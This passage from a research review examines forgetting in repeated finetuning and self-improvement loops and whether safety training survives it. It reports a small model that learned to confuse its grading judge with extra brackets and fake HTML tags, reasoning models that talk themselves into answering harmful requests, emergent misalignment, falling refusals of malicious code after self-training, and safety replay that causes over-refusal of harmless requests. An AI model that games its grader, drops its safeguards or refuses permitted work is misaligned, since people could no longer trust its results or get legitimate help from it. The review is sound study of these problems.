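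The advantage of resets did not carry over to a second task, following general instructions with GPT-4.1 Nano as the judge. Resets beat a fixed reference by 0.5 points on the smallest model but lost by 0.5 and 3.6 points on the larger ones. Gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients directly and needs no reference model, worked better on this task.

Their experiments on school maths show how much the value of a KL penalty depends on the reward. They used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The reward came from a rule that checked the final answer in one set of runs, and from a small language model that graded each response against the correct answer in the other. The table shows true accuracy.

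| Training | Rule, 0.5B | Rule, 1.5B | Model as judge, 0.5B | Model as judge, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| No penalty | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularisation | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The KL penalty was useless or harmful when a rule scored the answers. When a judge scored them, training improved the model with the penalty and ruined it without. The smaller model, trained without the penalty, learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. A self-improving model that grades its own work is closer to the judge case, and may not have the correct answers to check against. Gradient regularisation did best in all four columns, but it doesn't keep a model close to its earlier version, and these experiments did not test whether old abilities survived.

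Even a correct reward can favour some skills over others. On a harder maths benchmark, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with a rule-based reward and no penalty scored 15.2 percent on the hardest fifth of question categories after 250 steps, then fell to 14.3 percent by step 1,000. Its score on the easiest fifth rose from 87.0 to 87.9 percent over the same period. With gradient regularisation, scores on both fifths kept improving. These differences are small, but a rising average could hide much larger ones in a longer run.

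### Replay during reasoning training

Replay can help a model retain old abilities without a reference model. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) added replay to reinforcement learning on visual reasoning problems. Their method, RECAP, mixes these problems with data on locating objects in images and reading text. Tasks with checkable answers use a reward, and the rest use the ordinary SFT loss.

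RECAP also adjusts how much each objective counts. Over a sliding window of recent steps, a program measures how fast each loss is falling (c) and how much it fluctuates (i). With K objectives, the weight on objective k is

K · exp((cₖ + iₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((cⱼ + iⱼ)/T).

Weight shifts from objectives the model masters early, such as correct formatting, to those that are still improving or unstable. The group set T to 5.

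They trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL without a KL penalty, except in one comparison that combined replay with a KL penalty (β = 0.01). LISA tests whether a model can mark the object a question refers to, OCRBench v2 tests reading text in images, and MMMU-Pro tests reasoning across academic subjects. The last column is the average score across all nine benchmarks in the paper.

| Training | LISA | OCRBench v2 | MMMU-Pro | Average of nine |
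|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.1 | 39.5 | 25.6 | 46.4 |
| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 33.9 | 52.9 |
| Equal replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 31.9 | 51.6 |
| Equal replay and KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 29.6 | 50.1 |
| RECAP | 67.2 | 39.7 | 34.2 | 54.7 |

Training on reasoning alone caused less forgetting than the paper's phrase "significant forgetting" suggests. Scores fell on only two of the nine benchmarks, by less than a point on OCRBench but seriously on LISA. Every form of replay prevented most or all of that second drop. The LISA result fits the earlier evidence that replay protects the skills it covers, since locating objects from a description is close to what LISA tests. The OCRBench results fit less well, because equal replay included practice at reading text and still scored slightly below reasoning alone.

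Equal replay also slowed the new learning, probably because it left less room for reasoning problems. Adding the KL penalty slowed learning further and did not improve LISA results further, though it recovered the small loss on OCRBench.

RECAP had the best average, 3 points above equal replay, but its weighting seems unlikely to explain that lead. Late in training, the speeds of improvement were all close to 1, and the largest fluctuation was about 0.3. With T at 5, a fluctuation of that size changes the ratio of two weights by only 6 percent. Larger differences early in training may have had lasting effects, or some of the lead may be chance. The evidence that replay helps LISA is stronger, because every replay variant the group tried showed a benefit.

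## Loops in which a model trains on its own output

In a self-improvement loop, the model from one round generates training data for the next. Yang and colleagues count such a loop as self-improvement even if it uses an outside verifier or teacher. Several groups have run loops of three to ten rounds, mostly on models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. These are the most direct tests of whether forgetting builds up over rounds, but few used replay or a KL penalty, and noisy measurements make some results hard to interpret.

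### Self-written training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, a method in which a model writes its own finetuning text. The model reads a passage and lists statements that follow from it. A program finetunes the model on this list, called a self-edit, then tests it on questions about the passage without showing it the passage again. To improve the self-edits, the group sampled five for each passage, kept the one that led to the best answers, and trained the model to write more like it. They had first tried PPO and GRPO but found both unstable.

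The method works well for a single passage. Qwen2.5-7B answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly before finetuning and 33.5 percent after finetuning on the passage alone. Adding self-edits to the finetuning data raised this to 39.7 percent. After two rounds of SEAL training, the model's self-edits raised it to 47.0 percent, slightly more than GPT-4.1's statements did.

The group then gave the model a stream of passages, finetuned it on a new self-edit for each one, and retested it on all the earlier passages. Over eight edits, accuracy on the earlier passages gradually declined but never collapsed completely. Each score has a standard error of 2 to 4 points, so the overall trend is more reliable than the change from any single edit. Eight edits are too few to show whether the decline would level off.

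Zweiger and colleagues used no remedy because they wanted a baseline. Lack of capacity probably didn't cause the decline. When they trained the model on self-edits for 200 passages in one run, it answered 43.8 percent of the questions about them, slightly less than when it trained on each passage separately. As in the 1989 experiments on addition tables, the model could learn the material all at once but forgot some of it when trained on it in sequence.

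SEAL's reward may also contribute to forgetting. It scores a self-edit only on questions about the passage it came from, so a self-edit that damages everything else can still earn the full reward. The SEAL paper suggests penalising losses on earlier tasks in the reward, which would train the model to write data that causes less forgetting, but does not test this. The penalty would also slow a procedure that already takes 30 to 45 seconds to finetune and test the model for each self-edit.

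### A KL penalty in a loop

Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, tested the KL penalty and concluded that it made matters worse. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote solutions to competitive programming problems, and a program ran each solution and gave a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. Lin trained the model in "campaigns" of 50 steps, each starting from the final checkpoint of the previous one.

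The table shows the share of solutions that passed at the start, peak and end of each campaign.

| Campaign | No KL penalty | β = 0.05 | β rising from 0.01 to 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.25 / 1.00 / 0.06 | 0.25 / 1.00 / 0.07 | 0.31 / 1.00 / 0.00 |
| Second | 0.63 / 0.96 / 0.75 | 0.56 / 1.00 / 0.10 | 0.63 / 1.00 / 0.06 |
| Third | 0.69 / 1.00 / 0.22 | 0.75 / 0.94 / 0.08 | 0.63 / 1.00 / 0.00 |

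Every model peaked near 100 percent in every campaign, and most then fell close to zero. Only the model without a penalty ever finished a campaign with a high score. According to Lin, the penalty prevents recovery because it ties each campaign to the damaged model left by the previous one.

Resetting the reference model after every round does carry this risk, but the explanation doesn't fit the table well. Models trained with a penalty still climbed to between 0.94 and 1.00 in the second and third campaigns, so the penalty wasn't holding them at a low level. They also ended the first campaign near zero, when there had been no earlier campaign to damage them. Models trained with the rising penalty ended lower than those with the constant one in all three campaigns, even though the rising penalty was always weaker.

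A β of 0.05 was also too small to guarantee that responses would keep much of their original probability. With rewards between 0 and 1, the tilting formula allows a response to fall to exp(−20), or two billionths, of its original probability. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about stronger penalties.

### How much of the collapse is real

The way the scores were measured is a bigger problem. According to Lin's appendix, the score at each step is the share of 16 sampled solutions that pass the tests for one randomly chosen task. Many values in the table, such as 0.06, 0.25, 0.63 and 0.75, are indeed sixteenths rounded to two decimals. Such a score depends heavily on whether the chosen task was easy.

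This alone could produce the peaks. If a model reliably solves 6 percent of the problems, a campaign of 50 random problems will include at least one of them 95 percent of the time, and the peak will be 1.00. A hard problem at the last step would look like a collapse. The same effect would also explain why models that had just scored between 0.00 and 0.07 began the second campaign at 0.56 to 0.63, before any further training. Lin doesn't give the number of random seeds for these results, so each column may come from a single run.

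Lin's other measurements suggest that the models kept more ability than the table implies. In one test, Lin took a checkpoint from the peak of a long run and another from after its apparent collapse, and trained each for 20 more steps. Over those steps, the first averaged 0.27 and the second 0.24, and the second started at 0.41. Lin presents their final scores, 0.81 and 0.00, as a stark contrast.

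Lin also retested the final checkpoints from chains of shorter campaigns run without a penalty. On new Python problems, they scored 45.6 percent after three campaigns and 41.5 percent after five, while an untrained Qwen model more than four times their size scored 34.2 percent. In another of the paper's evaluations, which used different problems, the score after five campaigns was only 12.3 percent. The two sets aren't directly comparable, but the checkpoints' lead over a much larger model shows that they can still write code.

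Some of the collapse may still be real. In a single 200-step run, the score rose from 25 to 81 percent in the first 50 steps, then fell to near zero by the end. A real collapse is plausible because Lin used plain REINFORCE, which, unlike GRPO, still raises the probability of whichever 16 responses it sampled on a problem that the model always solves. These updates cancel out on average, but in any one run they can make the responses less varied.

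Lin attributes the decline to over-optimising one task, not to forgetting across tasks. The problems came from the same distribution throughout, so the experiment is much better evidence about whether a loop stays stable than about whether a KL penalty protects other abilities.

### Ten campaigns in a row

Lin then compared three ways to prevent decline, using chains of ten campaigns with up to 20 steps each. The first, early stopping, starts each campaign from the best checkpoint of the previous one and ends it three steps after the point where the previous one peaked. The second replaces REINFORCE with GRPO. The third uses a controller, CARE, that shortens or repeats campaigns after a large drop. The table gives final scores for the 7-billion-parameter model.

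| Training | Final score | 95 percent interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with CARE | 13.8% | 2.8–27.3 | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0 | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1 | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1 | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO each did much better than plain REINFORCE, though the intervals overlap. Early stopping used about half the computing time, so some of its benefit may come from training less. Combining the two didn't help on average, because one of the three runs dropped to zero in its last campaign. On a 3-billion-parameter model, GRPO reached 6.8 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for REINFORCE and 9.5 percent with CARE.

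None of these chains produced much improvement. Lin reports that the untrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 25 percent in a single evaluation. If that score is comparable to the chains' scores, even the best method's final score was no higher than the untrained model's.

The chains hint that losses may not compound. Averaged over the runs, the score at the end of a REINFORCE campaign was 0.19 after the first, 0.11 after the third and 0.23 after the sixth, then stayed between 0.11 and 0.15. The scores would have fallen steadily if every campaign had removed a fixed share of the model's ability.

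With both REINFORCE and GRPO, the score fell by about 17 points from its peak to the end of a campaign. Lin takes this as evidence that GRPO doesn't prevent collapse. But the peak is the best of about twenty noisy scores, so it would exceed the last score even if the model never changed. If the scores varied around a constant level with a standard deviation of 9 points, the average gap between the peak and the last score would be 17 points.

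The ten-campaign chains used neither a KL penalty nor replay, so they don't show how either would work over ten rounds. They also don't show that long training on a model's own responses must fail, since Nvidia's prolonged GRPO run kept improving through repeated reference resets.

### Telling real losses from noise

A companion study, *Repeated post-training is not Self-improving* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), has a similar weakness. It trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on coding problems in chains of three campaigns. Each campaign after the first used the previous one's last checkpoint as both its starting point and its reference model, so the reference was in effect reset every round. The study compared five ways of choosing settings such as β and the learning rate. With four of them, the peak score was lower in the last campaign than in the first.

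The falls were 1/16 or 2/16 and came from a single seed. When the group repeated the experiment with up to three seeds, the average changes ranged from a fall of 0.125 to a rise of 0.167, and they could not statistically distinguish any of the five methods. They interpret the falls as "scientific amnesia", meaning that the pipeline doesn't learn from one campaign how to improve training in the next, which they distinguish from a model forgetting old skills. Every chain used a DPO reference model, so the study can't show whether it helped.

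*One Byte, One Token* (2026) gives a clearer case of DPO causing damage. It describes training a 27-billion-parameter model with DPO on the model's own responses to reduce repetition and other faults. The share of bad responses fell from 11.9 to 7.7 percent, but accuracy on 300 school maths problems dropped from 97.7 to 80.7 percent, and responses became three times as long. The drop in accuracy is far too large to be sampling noise. DPO's built-in reference model did not prevent it, but adding a finetuning stage before DPO restored the score.

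In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran a frozen Qwen3-8B through the same tests as their trained models to find out how much apparent change is noise. They first used a common procedure, taking one answer per problem with random sampling turned off. Between two tests on 200 maths problems, the frozen model appeared to lose 9 problems it had solved and gain 6 it had not. Most such changes came from the way a server groups requests, which slightly alters its arithmetic. When the researchers drew 128 answers per problem and compared success rates, the frozen model lost one problem and gained none.

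Real losses remained after the group controlled for noise. They finetuned the model for three rounds on its own answers to 256 problems per round. One version, based on a method called STaR, kept the answers that matched an answer key. The other kept those that agreed with the majority of eight samples, so it needed no key. On a set of 1,163 problems, the STaR version lost 106 that the model had previously solved and the majority version lost 88, compared with typically 8 for the frozen model.

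STaR's average accuracy on these problems rose by 5.6 points in the same run, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would have missed the losses. More than half of the losses were larger than any change in the frozen model's success rates. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, found a similar pattern after one small round of medical finetuning. Across four unrelated tests, 3.56 percent of answers became wrong and 3.61 percent became right, so average accuracy barely changed.

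Xu and colleagues chose problems that were borderline for the model, which makes losses easier to find. An ordinary test would probably show a smaller share of problems lost. The lost problems were also in maths, the subject of the training, so the result doesn't show how much the model forgot in other subjects. Still, it shows that three rounds of training on correct answers can remove some abilities while adding others.

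Self-training mostly made the model more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. On 22 competition problems that the untrained model almost never solved, self-training detectably improved performance on at most two in any run, while training on answers from a stronger model improved it on 8 to 11.

The majority vote gave poor warning of collapse. In a reinforcement learning version, the model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer. Evaluation on competition problems showed that the model had collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs, after one, two or three updates. In one run, the accuracy of the majority answer rose from 77.9 to 85.1 percent between the update that damaged the model and the one that completed the collapse. Over the same period, the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47 to 96 percent, but a loop that monitored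 only its own agreement would have continued.

### Why replaying a model's own output is different

Real data stays the same across training rounds, whereas self-generated replay depends on the model that generates it. If each round samples from the latest model, anything missing from one round's sample is likely to be missing from the next.

A model trained on its own output is most likely to lose rare knowledge. Suppose one in a thousand of the documents a model generates mentions a certain fact, and each round trains the model to match 1,000 documents sampled from the previous round's model. Even if training is perfect, there is a 37 percent chance that no document in the first sample mentions the fact, in which case the model loses it permanently. After ten rounds, the chance that the fact has disappeared is 84 percent. This happens even though no round is biased against the fact and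 its expected share stays at one in a thousand.

In a 2024 paper, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly trained models on the output of earlier models. The models first lost the rare parts of the original distribution and then produced an increasingly narrow range of output. The researchers called this model collapse. A language model degraded only slightly when they kept 10 percent of the original data in each round.

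Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed the same year how much depends on whether new data replaces the old. For linear regression, they proved that if each round trains only on the previous model's output, the error after n rounds is n times the error after the first. If the developer keeps all the data, including the original real data, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times the first. This is because the data from round i makes up only a fraction 1/i of the total, so its contribution to the squared error shrinks as 1/i², and the sum

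1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The real data can become a tiny share of the total without the error growing without limit. Experiments with small language models also found that keeping the old data prevented collapse.

These results don't apply directly to finetuning loops. They concern models that learn from unselected output, while most self-improvement methods discard wrong answers, and this filtering adds information from outside the model. They also measure how well each new model fits the original data, whereas a finetuned model can forget skills that its finetuning data never covered.

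Selecting correct answers doesn't prevent narrowing, however, because a filter that checks only the final answer accepts many versions of the same solution. *Progress or Regress?* (2024) studied repeated training on a model's own responses, with no outside data. According to Lin's summary, scores on the trained task rose, but responses became less varied and the model did worse on unfamiliar kinds of problem. It also favoured easier problems over harder ones.

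Self-generated data can be useful when real data stays in the training mixture. Yang (2026) reports in the Stanford dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* that a model can improve its own pretraining by generating extra text from a fixed stock of human writing, without help from a stronger model. The human writing remains available as an anchor, unlike in a loop that trains only on its latest output.

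### Letting the model choose its replay

A self-improving model would also have to decide which old abilities to rehearse. Cho and colleagues tested whether a model can make that choice. They gave Qwen3 models a list of old tasks, and a frozen copy of each model wrote questions and answers for some of those tasks. The researchers mixed these examples with the new training data and tested the models on four tasks that were not on the list.

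Replaying all four listed tasks also protected abilities that were not on the list. When the 4-billion-parameter model learned to classify opinions in Chinese text, its average score on the four unlisted tasks fell by 4.3 points with no replay and by 4.0 points with replay of a single task. With replay of all four listed tasks, it rose by 1.1 points, about the same as when the replay used real examples. The score on the new task rose by almost 28 points in every case.

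The group then limited replay to two of the four listed tasks and trained the models on medical questions. When the largest model picked the two after seeing a description of the new task, it kept 95.7 percent of its previously correct answers on the unlisted tasks, compared with 92.9 percent for a random choice. The smaller models chose no better than chance. The result suggests that some models can predict, at least roughly, what training on a new task will damage, but it is not known whether the advantage would keep growing in much larger models.

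Most of this evidence comes from single updates. The group tried two updates in a row with one seed and got mixed results. They leave open how a model should revise the list as it learns. A loop would have to add each new skill to the list, and the model could rehearse it well only if it had learned it well. Proposing new tasks seems harder than choosing from an existing list. A small trial in which the model suggested its own additions ended with lower accuracy.

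### Starting again from the base model

Many self-training methods avoid cumulative forgetting by discarding the finetuned weights after each round. Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced one such method, STaR, in 2022. The model writes step-by-step solutions to a set of questions, and a program keeps those that reach the right answer. When the model gets a question wrong, it receives the answer as a hint and tries again. The developer then finetunes the original model on the collected solutions and uses the finetuned model to write a better set for the next round.

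The final model has therefore gone through only one round of finetuning. ReST-EM, the method that SEAL uses to train its self-edits, also restarts from the base model. In 2023, Avi Singh and colleagues compared restarting with continuing from the latest weights. Both approaches did about equally well on the trained task, but the restarted models did better on other tasks.

The main drawback of restarting is repeated training on the same examples. Suppose each round adds 10,000 examples and the developer keeps them all. Over 100 rounds, continuing from the latest weights means training on 1 million examples. Restarting every round means training on everything collected so far each time, for a total of 50.5 million. Restarting only every tenth round reduces the total to about 6.4 million, but lets forgetting build up for nine rounds in between.

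STaR avoids this growth by having the model answer the same questions in each round, so the dataset stays about the same size. But a model that is meant to keep learning new things needs new questions, so its dataset must either grow or drop older material.

Restarting also preserves only what the developer can express as training data, so a skill acquired through reinforcement learning has to be passed on as example responses. These examples become less like the base model's own responses as the loop advances, and by round 50 a much-changed model is writing them. SFT on unfamiliar responses tends to cause more forgetting than training on the model's own. The last finetuning run could therefore be long and harmful, and might itself need replay or a KL penalty.

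Restarting also does not remove errors from the data. If the model in round five writes a plausible but wrong solution that passes the filter, it stays in the collection until someone removes it. A developer can inspect a dataset and delete bad examples, but changes already made to the weights are much harder to identify and undo.

### Learning without changing the weights

An agent can also learn through records kept outside the model, such as notes and reusable procedures, but only if it can use them well. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests this with the model's weights frozen. It has 120 professional tasks, each made up of five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass each assignment to reach the next.

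Each of the 17 systems got feedback after a failed attempt and one chance to revise. The best, Claude Code running Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the tasks. Across all the systems, the second chance raised the share of assignments passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points.

These scores depend on how hard the work is and on how well the agents learn from experience. An agent that fails the first assignment also misses the other four, which lowers its total. The results therefore don't measure how much the records helped, but they suggest that stored experience is not yet a dependable substitute for training. A developer could combine the two, letting an agent learn through its records day to day and occasionally finetuning the original model on the best records.

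## Whether safety training survives repeated finetuning

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, be honest and avoid harming users. A model learns these behaviours in finetuning, as it does other skills, and later finetuning can make it forget them. Researchers have measured refusals far more often than honesty or other values.

### Weaker refusals after harmless training

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that finetuning on common, harmless datasets can weaken a model's safety training, though less than finetuning on harmful data does.

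Later tests have found the same thing, with large differences between tasks. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 2 7B safety training and then finetuned it on a single harmless task. The attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that the model goes along with, was 66.0 percent after training on school maths, 46.4 percent after Python code and 6.2 percent after labelling film reviews. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes a related problem in reasoning models. After harmless training in maths or coding, they can write reasoning that justifies answering a harmful request, and then answer it.

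Repeated finetuning makes the loss of safety training worse, but perhaps at a slowing rate. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained two chat models on code completion, German summaries and science questions, in all six orders. The table shows the attack success rate averaged over the six orders, so each task appears equally often at each position.

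| Model | Before | After one task | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.1% | 64.3% | 70.8% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.8% | 23.2% | 29.7% | 33.5% |

Most of the damage came with the first task. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6 to 52.1 percent depending on the order of the tasks, and three tasks are too few to show where the rate would settle.

After training, the models refused both harmful and harmless requests less often. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, Llama's refusal rate fell from 72.4 percent to 12.3 percent. A fall in refusals is therefore partly an improvement, and a fair test has to include both kinds of request.

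These are small open models from 2023 and 2024, so the exact rates may not carry over to the strongest current ones.

### Mixing in safety examples

The obvious form of replay is to add harmful requests paired with safe answers to the new data. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a few hundred such examples made models considerably safer without lowering their general scores. Adding too many made the models refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, which is now usually called over-refusal.

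Alssum and colleagues needed similarly little safety data. Their method, dark experience replay, combines the two remedies by replaying stored safety prompts and penalising the model for moving away from the safety-trained model's token scores on them. In the maths test, adding 250 safety examples to 5,000 maths problems cut the attack success rate from 66.0 to 0.5 percent, while maths accuracy fell from 24.8 to 22.0 percent. Elastic weight consolidation did much worse, leaving the attack success rate at 44.8 percent after maths finetuning. On the coding task, it also reduced the coding score from 20.7 to 8.5.

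In a harder version of the maths test, a tenth of the new data was harmful. Without a remedy, the attack success rate was 76.7 percent. Replay cut it to 2.3 percent with 250 safety examples and to 3.5 percent with 50.

Alssum and colleagues also tried a penalty that needs no safety data and keeps the model's internal activations on the new task close to those of the safety-trained model. This worked about as well as replay until the harmful share reached 20 percent, when the attack success rate jumped to 55.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for replay. The jump may be less sudden than it looks, because the paper reports identical attack success rates for this penalty with harmless data and with 10 percent harmful data on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error. Still, it makes sense that a penalty measured on the new data would protect least when that data directly teaches the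 opposite behaviour.

Replay led to more over-refusal than the activation penalty or no remedy. When a tenth of the data was harmful, the model trained on maths with replay refused 14.4 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful, compared with 3.0 percent for the activation penalty and 1.3 percent for no remedy. The comparison doesn't include the model before finetuning, which may already have refused some of these requests.

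Newer models show the same trade-off. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) reports that training with added refusals made Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3-8B resist over 90 percent of attacks, but also made them reject over 20 percent of harmless requests that seemed toxic. According to the paper, models represent harmful requests and these harmless ones similarly, so learning to refuse the former makes them refuse the latter too. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which training Qwen3-8B on its own refusals of harmful political requests cut its average rate of unsafe responses from 26 to 0.1 percent but raised its over-refusal rate from 2 to 74 percent.

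Choosing better examples may help more than adding more. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) looked for the most useful ones under a limited budget and found that adding too many made models reject harmless queries.

### Keeping the old model's faults

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared two forms of replay, using the same 500 safety prompts (350 harmful and 150 harmless) in every stage. In one, the model learned to reproduce a supplied safe answer to each prompt. In the other, it learned to match the original model's token scores, which works much like a KL penalty on replayed prompts. The table shows averages over three task orders.

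| Training | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| No remedy | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Supplied answers | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Matching the original | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
| Both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

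Penalizing divergence from the original models kept both finetuned models near their starting points, as intended, but it also preserved the originals' faults. The original Mistral answered about half of the harmful requests, and the original Llama refused nearly three quarters of these harmless ones. A developer who wants a safer model than the original has to supply better answers from another source.

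In these experiments the reference was always the original model. Resetting it after each task would also preserve any safety lost along the way.

Training on the supplied answers made both models safer than they had been at the start, but also made them refuse many more harmless requests. On XSTest, an easier set of such requests, Llama's refusals rose from 4.8 to 24.9 percent, compared with 4.5 percent when it was trained to match the original model. In two task orders on Mistral, using equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts lowered over-refusal on the harder set by 11 to 15 points, but raised the attack success rate by 1 to 6 points.

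Safety replay has an advantage over ordinary replay in a long series of tasks, because the developer doesn't have to divide the examples among a growing number of old tasks. A fixed set of safety examples can make up the same share of the training data in every round. But a model that gains new abilities can do new kinds of harm, and the set would have to grow to cover them.

### Emergent misalignment

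Besides weakening refusals, some narrow training causes emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in unrelated situations. For example, a model that has learned to write insecure code may recommend self-harm when someone asks an everyday question.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared ways to prevent this during finetuning. They trained Qwen2.5 chat models on four datasets of subtly harmful answers, covering code, legal advice, medical advice and security advice. They then asked the models general questions and had another language model judge the answers.

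One defence added a KL penalty towards the original model, weighted at 0.1 and measured on the new training data. Another mixed in 5 percent ordinary instruction data, with harmless requests and helpful answers. The group either picked this data at random or selected examples that misaligned models predicted much worse than the original did. They excluded refusals from the selected examples because refusals made the trained model's answers less coherent.

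They also trained models on three legitimate tasks to measure how much the methods interfered with useful learning. The tasks were algebra with swapped operators (a plus sign might mean multiplication), questions about passages in Faroese, and school maths trained with reinforcement learning. In the table below, the misalignment columns are averages over the four harmful datasets, and the other columns give accuracy.

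| Defence | Misaligned answers, 7B | Misaligned answers, 32B | Swapped algebra | Faroese | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 30.3% | 34.0% | 41.6% | 90.7% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 2.8% | 0.3% | 44.6% | 87.7% |
| Random ordinary data | 2.2% | 5.2% | 33.9% | 40.9% | 91.3% |
| Selected ordinary data | 1.0% | 4.5% | 35.7% | 40.3% | – |

All three defences removed most of the misalignment. The group prefers selected data, which did best on the smaller model and hardly affected legitimate learning, but the KL penalty did better on the larger model. Most of these results come from single runs, so small differences mean little.

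The penalty kept the model from learning swapped algebra, much as it kept a model from learning Korean in the experiments by Han and colleagues. It did no harm on the Faroese task, although Faroese is also unfamiliar to the model. The answers in that task come straight from the passage, so the model may need to change less than the unfamiliar language suggests.

The ordinary data left more answers incoherent than the KL penalty did. With random examples, the 7-billion-parameter model gave incoherent answers to 18 percent of the general questions, the same as with no defence. The rate was 13 percent with selected examples and 1 percent with the KL penalty.

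It isn't clear how much of this is forgetting. Kaczér and colleagues consider lost safety training a partial explanation, since harmless data can cause a milder version of the same effect. They also cite Soligo and colleagues, who argue that a model can become generally misaligned with smaller weight changes than it needs to misbehave in only one area. On that account, the model is learning a simple new rule as well as losing an old one.

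Soligo and colleagues also found that after training with the KL penalty, a little further training without it causes misalignment to spread. A developer who finetunes repeatedly would therefore have to keep the penalty on in later rounds.

### Protecting the first tokens

A penalty could interfere less with new learning if it applied only where safety training has its main effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) argues that safety training mostly affects the start of a response. If the first few words are a refusal, the rest usually continues the refusal. Models with and without this training differ less as the response gets longer.

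The paper therefore proposes a finetuning loss that strongly resists changes to the model's predictions for the first few tokens and allows more change later. In a 500-token solution to a maths problem, almost all the text stays free to change. The method is less suited to tasks with short answers, because the first few tokens may be the whole answer.

A safe opening may not prevent a reasoning model from switching to compliance partway through its reasoning. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to constrain by their content instead of their position. It compares a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful questions, finds the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains those during finetuning.

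### Safety in self-training loops

*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct measurements of safety in self-training. It reports tests of four models before and after training with Absolute Zero, a method that uses no outside data. The model writes its own coding problems and learns by solving them, and a program checks the answers. The first two result columns give the percentage of safe responses on two sets of harmful requests.

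| Starting model | HarmBench | SALAD-Bench | Malicious code requests refused | Maths accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0 → 59.5 | 75.4 → 69.2 | – | 64.8 → 74.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 64.8 → 57.0 | 78.2 → 70.8 | – | 66.2 → 76.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 7B | 70.5 → 63.5 | 82.1 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 0.6 | 54.0 → 72.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder 14B | 66.5 → 60.8 | 73.4 → 67.7 | 32.5 → 5.0 | 54.8 → 78.6 |

Every safety score fell. HarmBench has only 400 requests, and its declines are not much larger than sampling noise for any one model. SALAD-Bench has more than 21,000, so its scores are less noisy. The most striking drop was in refusals to write malicious code, where the smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of 160 requests to refusing one. The group also repeated the training on two models for 200 steps, testing every ten steps, and safety gradually declined over the whole run.

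The self-written problems contained nothing harmful. When the group replaced reinforcement learning with SFT on the correct solutions, the smaller coding model's HarmBench score fell further, to 52.3 percent. This fits the general finding that SFT tends to cause more forgetting than reinforcement learning.

These results are weaker evidence about the loss of safety training than they seem, because the two general Qwen models came straight from pretraining and had little safety training to lose. Two other self-trained agents provide better evidence. One started from the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B and became less safe on a test of agent behaviour. The other, which operates a computer, refused some harmful instructions before self-training but carried them out afterwards.

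Shao and colleagues don't mention using replay or a KL penalty during this self-training, so the results don't show that either remedy fails. Afterwards they tried to repair the model with DPO on 1,000 pairs of safer and less safe answers. This raised the smaller general model's HarmBench score from 59.5 to 62.8 percent, still below the original 64.0. They argue that developers have limited control over the data in such a loop, which makes it hard to add safety examples. Developers do have limited control over the problems the model writes, but if they run the loop, they can still add a fixed set of safety examples to every batch.

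Xu and colleagues found no clear decline in refusals over their three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B. Refusals appeared to drop by 10 points in an early test with 10 prompts, but the drop disappeared with 50 prompts. Three repetitions of the larger test gave drops of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, so they conclude only that any change was smaller than about 11 points. Their test could easily have missed declines as large as those on HarmBench.

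An agent's safety can also decline even when its weights never change. Shao and colleagues let a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B store lessons from its past work. After three rounds, its refusal rate on malicious code requests had fallen from 99.4 to 54.4 percent. Telling the agent to treat its memories only as references raised the rate to 66.9 percent.

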